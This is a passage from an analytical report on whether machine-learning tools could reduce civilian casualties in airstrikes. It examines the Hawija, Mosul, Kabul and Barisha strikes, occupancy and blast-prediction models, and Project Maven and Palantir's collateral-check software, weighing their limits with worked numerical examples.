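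None of the four warnings addresses what went wrong at Hawija. A transient alert is meant to detect people close to the target, but the explosion did damage far beyond the factory. There was no vehicle to confuse with another, and a protective sign on a distant building would have been outside the area planners were searching. Change detection might have revealed that people had moved into the district, and some of the dead had fled there from elsewhere in Iraq. But planners who expected to damage only a shed would have had little reason to act on that information.

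It would have been more useful to bar the standard method from rating the danger as low when a target is known to contain a large store of explosives. That simple rule needs no learned model, because everyone involved already knew what the factory made.

### Mosul al-Jadida, March 2017

In the al-Jadida district of West Mosul, an American bomb aimed at two snipers set off planted explosives. The main problem was that nobody knew who was inside the building. In the fullest official account, *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident*, Isler (2017) found that the explosion killed 101 civilians in the building and four next door, but he could not establish what had happened to another 36 people who may have been there. Task & Purpose reported that Iraqi civil defence officials first put the death toll at 278, then lowered it to 142 after the US findings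 came out. Residents insisted that several hundred had died.

According to Isler, the bomb alone should have damaged at most 16 to 20% of the building, at the front of the second floor. The planted explosives contained at least four times as much explosive material as the bomb. None of the four warnings could have detected these explosives or the factory's contents at Hawija.

Islamic State fighters had forced nearby families out of their homes, and a well-known neighbour invited them to shelter in his. Between 101 and 137 people took refuge on the lower floors. Iraqi soldiers watched the district for three days, with a direct view of the building, but neither they nor coalition surveillance saw anyone go in. Bad weather stopped overhead surveillance on 15 and 16 March, according to WEIS Radio's *US airstrike in Mosul caused explosion*, just before the strike on the morning of the 17th.

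A transient alert could not have helped, since the people were already indoors. Change detection had a slim chance of helping, because analysts would have needed images from before and after the families arrived, and some visible trace outside the house, such as an extra car. The swap alert and the symbol detector were not relevant to this case.

The coalition already had the most useful clue, because its surveillance had observed fighters driving families from their homes. Another of Lewis and Ilachinski's nine measures, though not one of their four starting points, is a tool that builds a civilian pattern of life from many kinds of information. Such a tool might have prompted somebody to ask where the families had gone. It would have had to overcome a strong expectation, because nearly all the intelligence described the district as an Islamic State stronghold prepared for battle.

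The case also shows the danger of using a detector to clear a strike. A detector scanning the outside of the building that morning would presumably have found no civilians, as the soldiers had. The commander would then have had two reassuring reports instead of one, both based on a view of the same walls. A notice that aircraft had been unable to observe the building for two days would have been more informative.

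### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard in Kabul. Three days earlier, a bombing at the city's airport had killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians. The strike cell, the team directing the attack, believed the car was carrying explosives for another attack on the airport. The driver was an aid worker. The strike killed as many as ten civilians, including up to seven children.

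General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), gave a timeline at a press briefing (CENTCOM, *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command and Pentagon*, 2021). Intelligence reports had repeatedly mentioned a white Corolla. At 8:52 a.m., one arrived at a compound that US forces associated with the Afghan branch of Islamic State and were watching with as many as six drones. They tracked the car for about eight hours. Its occupants visited a site that included an aid organisation's office and later loaded items that the team took for explosives. At 4:51 p.m., the car backed into the courtyard, about three kilometres from the airport. The missile hit it two minutes later.

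The strike cell made two mistakes: it took an aid worker for a bomber, and it didn't notice the children.

A swap alert would not have corrected the first mistake. When a reporter asked whether the team had confused one car with another, McKenzie replied that the team had picked this car at the suspected compound and followed it all day. The tracking was accurate, so a swap alert would have given no warning, which might even have made the team more confident that it had the right car.

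A transient alert had a better chance of revealing the children. According to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*, the Air Force inspector general's review found that video from two minutes before the launch showed a child in the courtyard, though nobody noticed at the time. McKenzie said a later look at the footage found a few partly obscured figures moving in the compound. The team had reported only two adults, one inside the car and one beside it. Software that marked another figure could have given the team a reason to stop and look again.

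It is less certain whether a detector would have found the child. The inspector general blamed the mistake partly on a lack of high-resolution video (Marguiles, 2025, *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*). One witness told investigators that the civilians had been "masked in the courtyard", according to documents quoted in the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*. Investigators also had an advantage over any software running that afternoon, because they knew that children had died and could replay the video as often as they liked.

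An alert would then have had to change somebody's mind within two minutes. The team believed the car could reach the airport very quickly, and chose to fire while it was parked because that seemed to put fewer civilians at risk. A warning about a child might have delayed the attack, but it would not have shown that the driver was innocent, and the team could have tried again on an emptier road.

Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that the inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, attributed the strike to confirmation bias, limited communication and the heightened sense of threat. Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for existing beliefs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* describes a series of assumptions the strike cell made over the eight hours. Once its members suspected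 a bomb, ordinary containers and stops could look like further evidence of one.

Lewis and Ilachinski suggested that in this case a transient alert, perhaps with an automatic pause, might have gained time, and that a civilian pattern of life might have cast doubt on the identification. US analysts treated a visit to a suspected enemy site as a sign of danger, but had no equivalent process for noticing visits to places that suggested innocence. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2021), a short version of the proposal, also argues that such a tool could have detected signs that the car was being used for humanitarian work.

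That would have required the office's address. McKenzie said "we now know" that the site included an aid organisation, which suggests that the team had not recognised it. CNA's 2023 leaflet describes a system that USAID, the US aid agency, was developing to let aid groups report their locations to militaries. Even with the address, a team that already believed in the threat might have explained the visit away.

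McKenzie told reporters that the strike had not been rushed, but also that the urgent threat had left no time to establish a pattern of life. Eight hours seems like enough time to look up an address. But the team was dealing with more than 60 intelligence reports from the previous 36 hours, some of them contradictory, and could easily have missed another alert.

### Finding people from the air

In all three cases, a detector could have helped only if the camera recorded some sign of the civilians. The camera in Kabul did, at least briefly. In Mosul, the families were under a roof, so even better software could not have detected them in footage from an ordinary camera.

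When people are outdoors, how easily a detector can find them depends heavily on their size in the image. Suppose, for illustration, that an image 1,920 pixels wide covers 100 metres of ground. Each pixel covers about five centimetres, so a person half a metre across the shoulders, seen from above, is about ten pixels wide. If the operator zooms out to cover 400 metres, the same person is only two or three pixels wide, and a child is smaller still. Detectors generally do worse on small objects, and COCO, a widely used collection of test images for object detectors, classes anything with an area below 32 by 32 pixels as small.

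This is a problem for the transient alert. A wide view gives more warning of people approaching but makes each person harder to detect, while a close view leaves out the street they will come from. A second camera can help if one is available.

Accuracy figures for other kinds of target are a poor guide to how well software can detect civilians. Lewis and Ilachinski mention Chinese software with a reported accuracy of 92% at identifying US military aircraft on runways. A parked aircraft is large, has a distinctive shape and stands on a clear surface, whereas a child beside a car may show only a head and one shoulder. Infrared can make people stand out on a cold night, but on a hot afternoon the ground may be almost as warm as they are.

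Video gives a detector more than one chance to find a person. If it had a 30% chance in each frame, and the frames were independent, it would find the person at least once in ten frames about 97% of the time. But successive frames are far from independent, because a wall that hides a child in one frame will usually hide the child in the next. More frames also mean more opportunities for false alarms. With an independent 1% chance of a false alarm in each frame, about one empty scene in ten would set off an alert within ten frames.

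A useful test would therefore count whole strikes rather than frames and use footage from the cameras and altitudes that crews rely on. It would report results separately for children, partly hidden people and poor weather. It would also need to include many strikes with no civilians present, which CNA's collection of harmful incidents does not contain.

### Adding a detector and replacing the observers

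A detector's effect depends heavily on whether it supports human observers or replaces them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a force plans 1,000 strikes and that unexpected civilians are present at 50 of them. Human observers notice the civilians in 25 of these cases and miss them in the other 25.

The force now introduces a detector that finds civilians in 80% of the cases where they are present and raises a false alarm on 10% of the other strikes. It produces 40 correct alerts and 95 false ones, or 135 in total. If people and software make their mistakes independently, the number of strikes at which both miss the civilians is:

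**missed strikes = 50 × share missed by people × share missed by the detector**

This gives 50 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 5. If the force uses the detector instead of the observers, it misses civilians at 10 strikes. That is still fewer than the 25 the observers missed alone, so a commander might conclude that the observers are no longer worth keeping.

Now suppose that smoke, distance and poor video cut the detection rate to 40%:

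| Who checks | Strikes missed if the detector finds 80% | Strikes missed if the detector finds 40% |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 25 | 25 |
| People and detector, independently | 5 | 15 |
| Detector alone | 10 | 30 |

Under the worse conditions, the detector still helps if people keep looking for civilians too, but replacing people with it puts civilians in more danger than having no detector. People notice civilians half the time in this example, so replacing them reduces the number of strikes in which civilians go unnoticed only if the detector finds civilians more often than that.

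Independence is a generous assumption, because people and software tend to find the same cases difficult, as the house in Mosul shows. In the worst case, the 80% detector finds everyone the observers have already noticed, plus civilians at another 15 strikes. Together they then miss civilians at 10 strikes, as many as the detector would miss alone. If the 40% detector finds only civilians the observers have already noticed, the number of strikes with missed civilians remains 25.

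Automation bias would also reduce the benefit. Suppose the observers' success rate falls from 50% to 25% once they have the software. With the 40% detector, and if the observers' and detector's mistakes are otherwise independent, the average number of missed strikes rises from 15 to 22.5, so most of the benefit is lost even though the force has kept its observers.

The detectors also raise false alarms. Only 20 of the better detector's 135 alerts, about one in seven, reveal civilians whom people would have missed. On the day of the Mosul strike, coalition forces carried out 81 weapon engagements in support of Iraqi troops. If a detector had falsely flagged a tenth of them, it would have interrupted about eight, some perhaps while soldiers were under fire. A force might reasonably accept such interruptions for a planned attack on a warehouse but not when troops need immediate help.

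A fall in the detection rate would be hard for staff to notice. If it dropped from 80% to 40%, alerts would fall only from 135 to 115 per 1,000 strikes, and staff could easily mistake the decline for an improvement. To discover the missed civilians, somebody has to promptly investigate strikes that produced no alert. According to the Dutch government, investigators of the Hawija strike did not trace video from the morning after the attack until March 2025, nearly ten years later.

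## Learned estimates of building occupancy and blast damage

The American casualty formula depends on how many people are in each building and how far the weapon's effects will reach. Researchers have built machine-learning models to estimate both. The occupancy models are already in military use, while the blast models come mostly from engineers who design safer buildings.

### Population density tables

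*A Bayesian Machine Learning Model for Estimating Building Occupancy* describes the system that produces Oak Ridge National Laboratory's density tables. The system covers more than 50 building types worldwide. It is Bayesian, meaning it starts from a rough estimate and revises it as evidence comes in.

Hardly anyone publishes the number of people per 1,000 square feet of a museum, so Oak Ridge staff calculate it from other figures. In an invented example, a 50,000-square-foot museum has 200,000 visitors a year, opens for eight hours a day on 300 days, and has 40 employees on duty. If a visit lasts two hours, an average of about 167 visitors are inside during opening hours. Adding the employees gives 207 people, or 4.1 per 1,000 square feet. If a visit lasts three hours, the answer is 5.8. Staff who don't know the length of a visit can enter a range, and the system includes that uncertainty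 in the result.

The system reports a low, middle and high estimate (the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles) for day and night. The first few observations change the estimates most. For schools in Tokyo, the starting estimate allowed for as many as 200 people per 1,000 square feet. Data from a single school cut that to about 20, and after ten schools the estimates changed little.

For hospitals in the Philippines, Oak Ridge put the middle estimate of daytime occupancy between 3.39 and 3.81 people per 1,000 square feet. That narrow range describes the typical hospital, but a particular hospital could be half empty or have patients in the corridors, and more data on other hospitals would not show which.

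Much of this information never reaches a commander, because the American worksheet has room for only one density per period. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say the tables use standard maximum densities, which should make peacetime forecasts err on the high side. They also warn staff never to present the result as a precise "casualty count".

Oak Ridge's occupancy estimates for homes have no error range. Woody, Urban and colleagues (2022) explain in *Challenges In Modeling Residential Building Occupancy* that Oak Ridge calculates residential densities from census and survey figures, which it treats as true. That may be reasonable where the census is good, but Venezuela and Mali report household sizes without dwelling sizes, so staff had to find substitutes for the missing data, and North Korea's figures may be unreliable. Since most people are at home at night, these residential estimates often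 matter most for a night strike.

Floor area can also mislead. Oak Ridge had counted only the physical building until *What the People are Within, the Buildings Express Without* (2018) examined whether schools in some parts of the world use courtyards and sheltered outdoor areas enough to change the results. The project's staff acknowledged that their own cultural assumptions shaped their estimates.

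### Population maps

Gridded population maps divide a country into squares and estimate how many people live in each. These maps could help planners choose between two districts, but they are much less useful for choosing between two neighbouring houses.

*OpenHamoye* (2026), a mapping project for Nigeria, explains how WorldPop, a widely used population map, estimates where people live. WorldPop divides census totals for large areas among squares about 100 metres across. A random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, sets each square's share using land cover, building density, slope and distance from roads.

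Oak Ridge's own map, LandScan, has squares about one kilometre across. Both maps were too coarse for *Integrating earth observation data into the tri-environmental evaluation of the economic cost* (2025), a study of that year's Los Angeles wildfire, which divided the population into 20-metre squares. Smaller squares still share out the same census total, so if half the residents have fled since the census, a finer grid will count them as present.

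The errors also follow a pattern. *Scaling and Population Loss in Mexican Urban Centres* (2025) compared another 100-metre map, GHS-POP, with official census counts in 69 metropolitan areas. The map tended to overestimate the population of city centres and underestimate that of the outskirts, where its errors were also larger. On average, it undercounted by about 172 people per census tract. Planners therefore can't assume that the errors will cancel out over many strikes. If most strikes were on the outskirts of cities, a map like this would keep underestimating the number of people at risk.

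Satellites can add newer information, such as how brightly an area is lit at night. *OpenHamoye* uses a yearly composite of night-time light with a resolution of about 500 metres. The composite removes the effects of clouds and moonlight, but it would also hide a sudden movement of people in the past week. In a war, a district may go dark because its residents have left or because the power station has stopped working.

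### Counting people by their phones

Phone data can show movement from hour to hour. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Nationwide Hourly Population Estimating at the Neighborhood Scale in the United States*, cite an earlier estimate that 3.94 million people are in Manhattan on a weekday, although only 1.62 million live there. Their own method estimates the population of each US neighbourhood for every hour:

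**people present = residents + people who have come in − residents who have gone out**

Only some people's phones report their location, and only some of the time, so 40 signals could come from 40 people whose phones all reported or from 400 people of whom one in ten did. Ning and colleagues point out that more data of the same kind cannot distinguish these cases. Telling them apart requires finding a place where the number of people is stable.

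The researchers chose high schools during lessons. Over several weeks, the number of different phones detected at a school levels off at roughly the number regularly there. Researchers can then divide that total by the number detected in a typical hour to get a correction factor. If the school has five phones and two appear in a typical hour, each detected phone represents 2.5 phones. The method then applies this correction to other places nearby.

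This correction is less reliable in war because schools close, which removes the stable reference point, and power cuts change how many phones report. In a hypothetical example, 40 phone signals multiplied by a factor of 2.5 correctly give 100 people in a neighbourhood. If a power cut then stops half the phones from reporting, the estimate falls to 50, though nobody has left. An analyst looking for signs of evacuation would mistake the drop for one, which is especially dangerous when a low count is a reason to go ahead with a strike. The same doubt applies to the phone-based estimates that Israel's army reportedly used in Gaza.

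Even in peacetime, each of the American estimates covers an area with 1,000 to 3,000 residents. They could show that a district is busier than usual, but not which building people are in.

### When people move

Displacement empties some buildings and crowds others, so an occupancy estimate can be right for a whole city but badly wrong for the building under attack. At a hypothetical density of six people per 1,000 square feet, a 2,000-square-foot house would contain 12 people, while the house in Mosul contained more than 100.

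Giving a range of occupancy estimates doesn't necessarily help. A city at war might have 100 schools, of which 95 are empty at night and five each shelter 200 people. If the high estimate is the 90th percentile, the low, middle and high estimates for a school at night are all zero. An analyst who uses the middle estimate will forecast no casualties at any school, including the five that are occupied. The average is ten people per school, so an analyst who uses it will slightly overstate the danger at the 95 empty schools and understate it twentyfold at the other five.

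The analyst needs recent information about that particular school, from an aid group's list of shelters or from somebody who has been there. Oak Ridge estimates the population of refugee camps using humanitarian organisations' figures, but families who move into a school or a neighbour's house are much harder to track. Oak Ridge's system also had no formal way to give old evidence less weight, and staff judged for themselves when data had become too old.

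A learned model might still be useful for flagging buildings where the usual density probably no longer applies, which is a more modest task than counting the occupants. It could do this by comparing shelter lists, recent images and phone activity.

### How blast spreads

An explosion sends a shock wave through the air. Engineers measure the wave's strength by its peak overpressure, the highest rise above normal air pressure, in kilopascals (kPa). Normal air pressure is about 101 kPa. In the open, the overpressure falls steeply near the explosion and more gradually farther away, as the energy spreads through a larger volume of air.

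Volume increases with the cube of distance, so the distance at which people feel a given pressure increases with the cube root of the amount of explosive:

**new distance = old distance × cube root of (new mass ÷ old mass)**

The distance at which a blast produces a given pressure grows with the cube root of the explosive's mass. Eight times the explosive therefore doubles the distance, and twice the explosive increases it by about 26%. Because area grows with the square of distance, doubling the explosive exposes about 59% more ground to the same pressure.

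The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure scales with the cube root of the explosive mass, so underestimating the mass by a tenth changes the distance by only about 3%. Unknown explosives at the target can cause a much larger error. If the target held ten times as much explosive as the bomb, and everything went off together in the open, each distance would more than double. The rule covers only the pressure wave, not fragments and flying debris, which behave differently.

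Cube-root scaling also assumes that the surroundings scale in proportion. Dennis (2024), in *A direction-encoded machine learning approach for peak overpressure prediction in urban environments*, uses this to study large explosions at a smaller scale. With a thousandth of the explosive, every length shrinks to a tenth, so a 20-metre building becomes a two-metre one.

Blast in the open is generally well understood, but obstacles make the shock waves interact in complicated ways, according to *MicroBlast, The Influence of Obstacle Orientation on the Variability of Blast Loading* (Dennis et al., 2025). A wall reflects the wave and raises the pressure in front of the wall. A street can channel the wave and keep it strong for longer, while a building shields some of the area behind it. A given pressure therefore reaches farther along some streets and less far behind buildings, so a circle on the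 map can be too large in one direction and too small in another.

### Neural networks for blast

Engineers can calculate blast effects with a physics simulation, which divides the air into small cells and works out how pressure moves between them. *'Circling the square', or the generalisation of a rapid predictor* (Karlsen, Dennis and Rigby, 2025) says these simulations are still too slow for many purposes, even on graphics processors. A neural network can learn from a few dozen simulations and then estimate the result for a new layout much faster.

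Dennis and Rigby (2023), in *The Direction-encoded Neural Network*, developed one at the University of Sheffield. Earlier networks located each point by its coordinates in a particular room or street, so they were useless if the layout changed. The Sheffield network describes a point by its immediate surroundings instead. The program first finds the shortest path the blast could take to the point, going around obstacles. It then measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in 16 directions, much as a robot vacuum cleaner does. For each direction, it calculates:

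**input = blast path length − distance to the obstacle, or zero if that is negative**

If the path is 9 metres long and a wall stands 7 metres from the point, the input is 2. A closer wall gives a larger number because its reflection should matter more, and a wall more than 9 metres away gives zero. One network handles points in direct view of the explosion, and a second handles points behind an obstacle.

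Dennis and Rigby trained the networks on about 355,000 examples from 25 simulations with randomly placed rectangular obstacles, then tested the networks on two new layouts. The average error was under 5 kPa, but errors approached 80 kPa in small areas where several walls stood close together. The networks put at least 93% of points in the right category for eardrum injury.

Behind obstacles, the average error was 42% in one layout and 58% in the other. Most of these pressures were low, so a large percentage error could mean only a few kilopascals. An error that size may not matter for predicting eardrum injuries, but it could for predicting broken windows. A planner would also be most tempted to assume that people are safe behind obstacles.

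Dennis later added the angle of each obstacle and the strength of the approaching wave so that the model could handle buildings of more varied shapes. The new version works outwards from the explosion and uses its own earlier predictions as inputs. Its percentage error rose from about 5% nearest the explosion to 36.5% in the outermost zone, partly because small errors accumulated.

*A Deep Surrogate Model for Robust and Generalizable Long-Term Blast Wave Prediction* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) predicts how the whole pressure wave moves over time. Most of the team work at China's National University of Defense Technology.

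| Model | Simulations used for training | Time for a new layout | Average error against simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennis and Rigby | 25 | Under 60 seconds | 16% and 24% in two layouts |
| Dennis | 40 | Under 30 seconds | 22% in one layout |
| Jing and colleagues | 45 | About 13 seconds | About 2% for new layouts |

The percentages can't be ranked fairly because the Sheffield models predict the peak pressure at each point, whereas Jing and colleagues averaged their error over 280 successive moments. Jing and colleagues also used buildings at most three metres tall and predicted the pressure at a height of three metres, so their test gives little evidence of how well the method would work for people at street level between apartment blocks.

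Speed is the clearest gain. The simulation that Jing and colleagues used took about 40 minutes per run, so 100 runs would take nearly three days. Their network could do them in about 21 minutes. Planners could then vary the aimpoint, the amount of explosive in the target and other uncertain factors, and see how often a nearby house would be in danger. This seems more useful to me than calculating a single radius more precisely.

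All three teams either warn or show in their results that predictions are less accurate for cases unlike the training data. Dennis and Rigby write that neural networks cannot reliably predict outside the range of their examples, and advise a full simulation for buildings that are not rectangular or walls that might break. When Jing and colleagues tested a charge heavier than most of their examples, the average error roughly doubled to 4%, and the error at the worst moment was 12%. But they held back only about a tenth of the cases from training, so the network had trained on charges nearly as large. A much bigger explosion, such as the one at Hawija, would be a far harder test.

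### A rule-based model of collateral damage

Someone still has to combine such estimates into a judgement about the attack. *Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) proposes a structured way to do this for one unusual kind of target, an enemy's AI system. The model is an ontology, a formal list of categories and relationships to which software can apply fixed rules. It does not learn from examples, and it does not predict blast or occupancy.

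The categories cover the target, the method of attack, and the likely effects on civilians, including how far they spread and how long they last. One rule requires staff to consider ways to reduce the harm if its probability is at least 0.75 and its severity is "severe". Another treats poor data about the target as a source of risk. Anyone reviewing the decision afterwards can see which values triggered a rule.

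Maathuis and Cools tried the model on one invented case, a cyberattack on a military decision-support system that shared infrastructure with hospitals. They gave the data a quality score of 0.45 and the harm a probability of 0.81. Both rules applied, and the suggested response was to delay the attack until the civilian systems could be separated.

The test shows that the rules work as written, but not that 0.81 was a good estimate or that 0.75 is the right cut-off, and it included no field data. The rule about poor data would still be worth adopting. Planners could treat a pre-war census or a month-old image as a reason for further checks, regardless of how many occupants it suggests.

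### Comparing forecasts with what happened

The blast networks have a similar gap, because their developers measured the errors against other simulations. The Sheffield team had checked its simulation software against small real explosions, but not against any in a city.

The 2020 explosion at the port of Beirut let researchers pair a simulated blast with real damage. In *A Mamba-Based Multimodal Network for Multiscale Blast-Induced Rapid Structural Damage Assessment*, Ma, Selvakumaran and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on satellite images of 19 disasters, none of them explosions, then tested how well it could sort buildings in Beirut into intact, damaged and destroyed. They scored the model's performance on each category from 0 to 100, deducting for missed cases and false positives.

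The model scored less than 1 for damaged buildings, partly because the earlier data used different damage categories. After training on local images, it scored 72. Adding each building's distance from the explosion made no difference, but adding the simulated blast raised the score to 78.

Even so, the evidence comes from one explosion and about ten test images. The model was also given images taken after the explosion, which a planner would not have before a strike, so it was detecting damage rather than forecasting it.

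Satellite images might supply the damage records that a proper test needs. Mueller, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring War Destruction from Space*, trained a model to find destroyed buildings in Aleppo. They left out buildings with moderate or severe damage because signs of such damage were not consistently visible. United Nations analysts had made the training labels from satellite images, and nobody had checked them on the ground.

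Tests can overstate how reliable a model's alerts will be if destroyed sites are more common in the test data than in actual use. Suppose 100 of 100,000 images show destruction, and a model detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 15% of the rest. It produces 90 correct alerts and 14,985 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are correct. If the developers test the same model on equal numbers of destroyed and undamaged sites, 86% of its alerts are correct.

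Images of rubble don't show who was inside. To test a casualty forecast, a military would have to save it before the strike, along with the assumed occupancy, aimpoint and weapon effects. Investigators would then have to find out where the weapon landed, what it damaged, who was there and who was hurt. They would have to visit the sites of a random sample of strikes, including those with no reports of harm.

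Recording the estimates of occupancy and injury rate separately matters because their errors can cancel out. Suppose planners expect 20 people in a building and think a quarter will be hurt, but only five people are there and all of them are hurt. The forecast of five casualties is correct even though both assumptions behind it are badly wrong, and the errors may not cancel out in the next forecast.

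Researchers can test occupancy estimates by counting people in buildings that are not targets. Oak Ridge compared its estimates with the population register for Shoto, a wealthy district of Tokyo. The register listed 1,414 residents, which was between the low and middle estimates. A useful wartime test would need similar counts from crowded shelters and half-empty districts, where good records are scarce.

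The sample of buildings checked would also need to be large. If investigators visited 300 buildings that a model had classified as empty and found nobody in any of them, the true error rate could still be about 1%. In a campaign of several thousand strikes, that could mean hitting dozens of occupied buildings.

Better blast models cannot make up for a wrong occupancy estimate. If planners believe a house is empty, the casualty formula multiplies by zero occupants and gives zero casualties, however accurately they have predicted the damage. A more precise radius could also leave civilians less protected. Suppose a new model lets planners reduce the radius from 100 metres to 70. A school 80 metres away then falls outside the collateral hazard area, and the procedure no longer requires planners to check whether people are sleeping there.

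## Project Maven and automated checks around a target

American forces already use machine-learning detectors in combat, mainly to find targets. The detectors come from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began with software for drone video and now includes a platform that can take a target from detection to strike. Palantir, the data company that builds the platform, also offers tools that search for civilians near a proposed target.

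### From drone video to Maven Smart System

Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, wanted software to screen it first. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's history of Project Maven, describes an early model that a start-up trained for $120,000. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. The deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, approved the project in April 2017 and wanted it in the field by the end of the year.

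The team met that deadline in Somalia, where special operations troops found the software useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later found that it could sometimes pick out people and vehicles, although more than half of its detections were wrong. During one raid, it marked someone hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed.

Other accuracy figures vary widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats an early report of about 80% accuracy for people, vehicles and types of building. Manson puts the first models' accuracy below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a news site's summary of reporting by The Intercept.

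These figures may not measure the same thing. Suppose 100 people appear in some footage and a detector makes 25 marks, 20 of them correct. Its marks are right 80% of the time, but it has found only 20% of the people. Anyone using it to look for civilians needs to know what share of the people it finds.

By the end of 2018, Maven had reached more than 60 sites. Google, an early partner, decided not to renew its contract after employees protested. Palantir developed a common display for Maven's detections and other intelligence, and this display became Maven Smart System.

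*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how people use the platform. Maven puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map, and US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image detectors draw a yellow box around a possible target, and a person checks the label. The user can then select the target, compare available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. Language models help users search documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

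In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using the platform matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. CSIS argues that the software can speed up decisions without losing rigour. The exercises are good evidence that the platform makes staff more productive, but they don't show how often the smaller team mistook a civilian object for a military one.

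After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to pass possible targets to Ukrainian forces. On its busiest day, the corps sent 267, an average of about one every five and a half minutes. Kraus reports that one officer described agreeing with the software's results as "Accept. Accept. Accept." A person formally approved each target, but at that pace, approval may add little to the software's results.

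Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that Palantir's software can now connect the sensor to the weapon automatically after a person approves a target. In trials, a soldier gave the approval on a phone or tablet.

### The van at Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance was trained on the compound. According to Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Manson's book first made Maven's part in the raid public in 2026.

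The attack killed two cousins, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and maimed their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat. Barakat says the cousins were driving him home from work at an olive press, had no weapons and didn't know about the raid. Their relatives also say they were civilians.

US Central Command rejected this. Its spokesman told NPR that the van had accelerated towards a helicopter after warning shots (*Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants*, 2020). When the helicopter hit the van, the men ran towards the compound without raising their hands. The troops took this as "hostile intent", and the helicopter fired again. The military classed the men as "enemy combatants", although they had not opened fire and it found no evidence that they were armed.

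NPR later sued for the Pentagon's internal assessment, and its *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) uses that assessment to reconstruct the last minute. At 11:26 p.m., troops saw the van approach a junction where US forces had just engaged fighters. It turned towards the compound, with American ground troops about 344 metres ahead. After it drove 165 metres along that road, an aircraft fired warning shots about 15 metres in front of it. NPR calculated that even at 15 miles an hour, the driver would have had only two or three seconds to react.

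A pilot reported secondary explosions, which he took as a sign of weapons in the van, but the assessment could not establish what the explosions were. The military never interviewed Barakat. An analyst recommended a top-secret annex on why the men counted as fighters, if the intelligence supported that, but Central Command later found no record of an annex. In NPR's *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians* (2024), the Pentagon acknowledged a new formal investigation. Shabibi writes that the Pentagon never released the results.

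If Manson's account is right, the detector correctly detected a vehicle on the road. The detection did not show who was inside. People inferred a threat from the way the van moved. Dana Pittard, a retired general, told NPR that both sides' behaviour made sense. Troops could reasonably protect themselves from an approaching van, and a driver who hears a shot in the dark might well keep going.

CNA's proposed alert for transient civilians would rely on much the same kind of detection. At Barisha, the troops seem to have treated the unexpected van as a possible attacker, so detecting it put the men inside in more danger. The same detection could have prompted an earlier warning, since at 15 miles an hour the van would have taken about 25 seconds to cover the 165 metres before the shots across its path.

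It is unclear how much the software changed the outcome. The Pentagon's assessment describes troops watching the van themselves, so they might have fired on it even without Maven. Or they might have noticed the van later, when it was closer and they had even less time.

According to Kraus, one Maven team member blamed Google for delays to the programme and wrote that without them, the ten civilians killed in a 2021 strike in Kabul would have lived. A detector might have revealed the children in the courtyard. But the Barisha strike suggests that detecting more people may not be enough, because somebody still has to consider that they may be civilians.

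### Searching around a target

Palantir engineers demonstrated two tools for finding civilians near a target at an AI exhibition in Washington in June 2025. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* explains both. The Collateral Concern Check is essentially a database search and needs no learned model:

1. The military chooses the data. The search always includes the no-strike list, and commanders can require others.
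2. The user sets a distance from the proposed target.
3. The software searches the chosen data for schools, hospitals, housing and other places of concern within that distance.
4. Staff can repeat the check at later stages of the targeting process.

The additional data can come from many places. Palantir's technical documentation page *Collateral Concern List* defines such a list as a collection of concerns that staff can refer to while developing a target.

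Arnav Jagasia, one of the engineers, said that the user chooses the radius, the data and the number of checks. Palantir provides the search, but how well it protects civilians depends heavily on the military's settings. One force could require a radius at least as large as the collateral hazard area and a new check just before launch, while another could use a smaller radius and check only once, days earlier.

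An empty result means only that the chosen data contain no entry within the chosen radius, so civilians may still be there. A search within 100 metres of a warehouse would miss a clinic 120 metres away, even if the weapon's effects could reach it. It would also miss a shelter that opened last week and isn't in the data. If a database records a hospital as a single point at its centre, 130 metres from the target, the search might miss it even though one ward is 70 metres away.

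More checks don't necessarily help. Three searches of the same month-old list will return the same result, and a commander might mistake the repetition for confirmation. A second search is useful when the data have changed or someone has corrected the radius.

### Confirming a possible civilian presence

Palantir recognises that no-strike data can be out of date. Its target-management software, Target Workbench, has an optional AI feature that can search news reports, aid groups' documents, photographs, videos and social media posts for newer information. Staff would struggle to review this material in time. Phone location data are another possible source.

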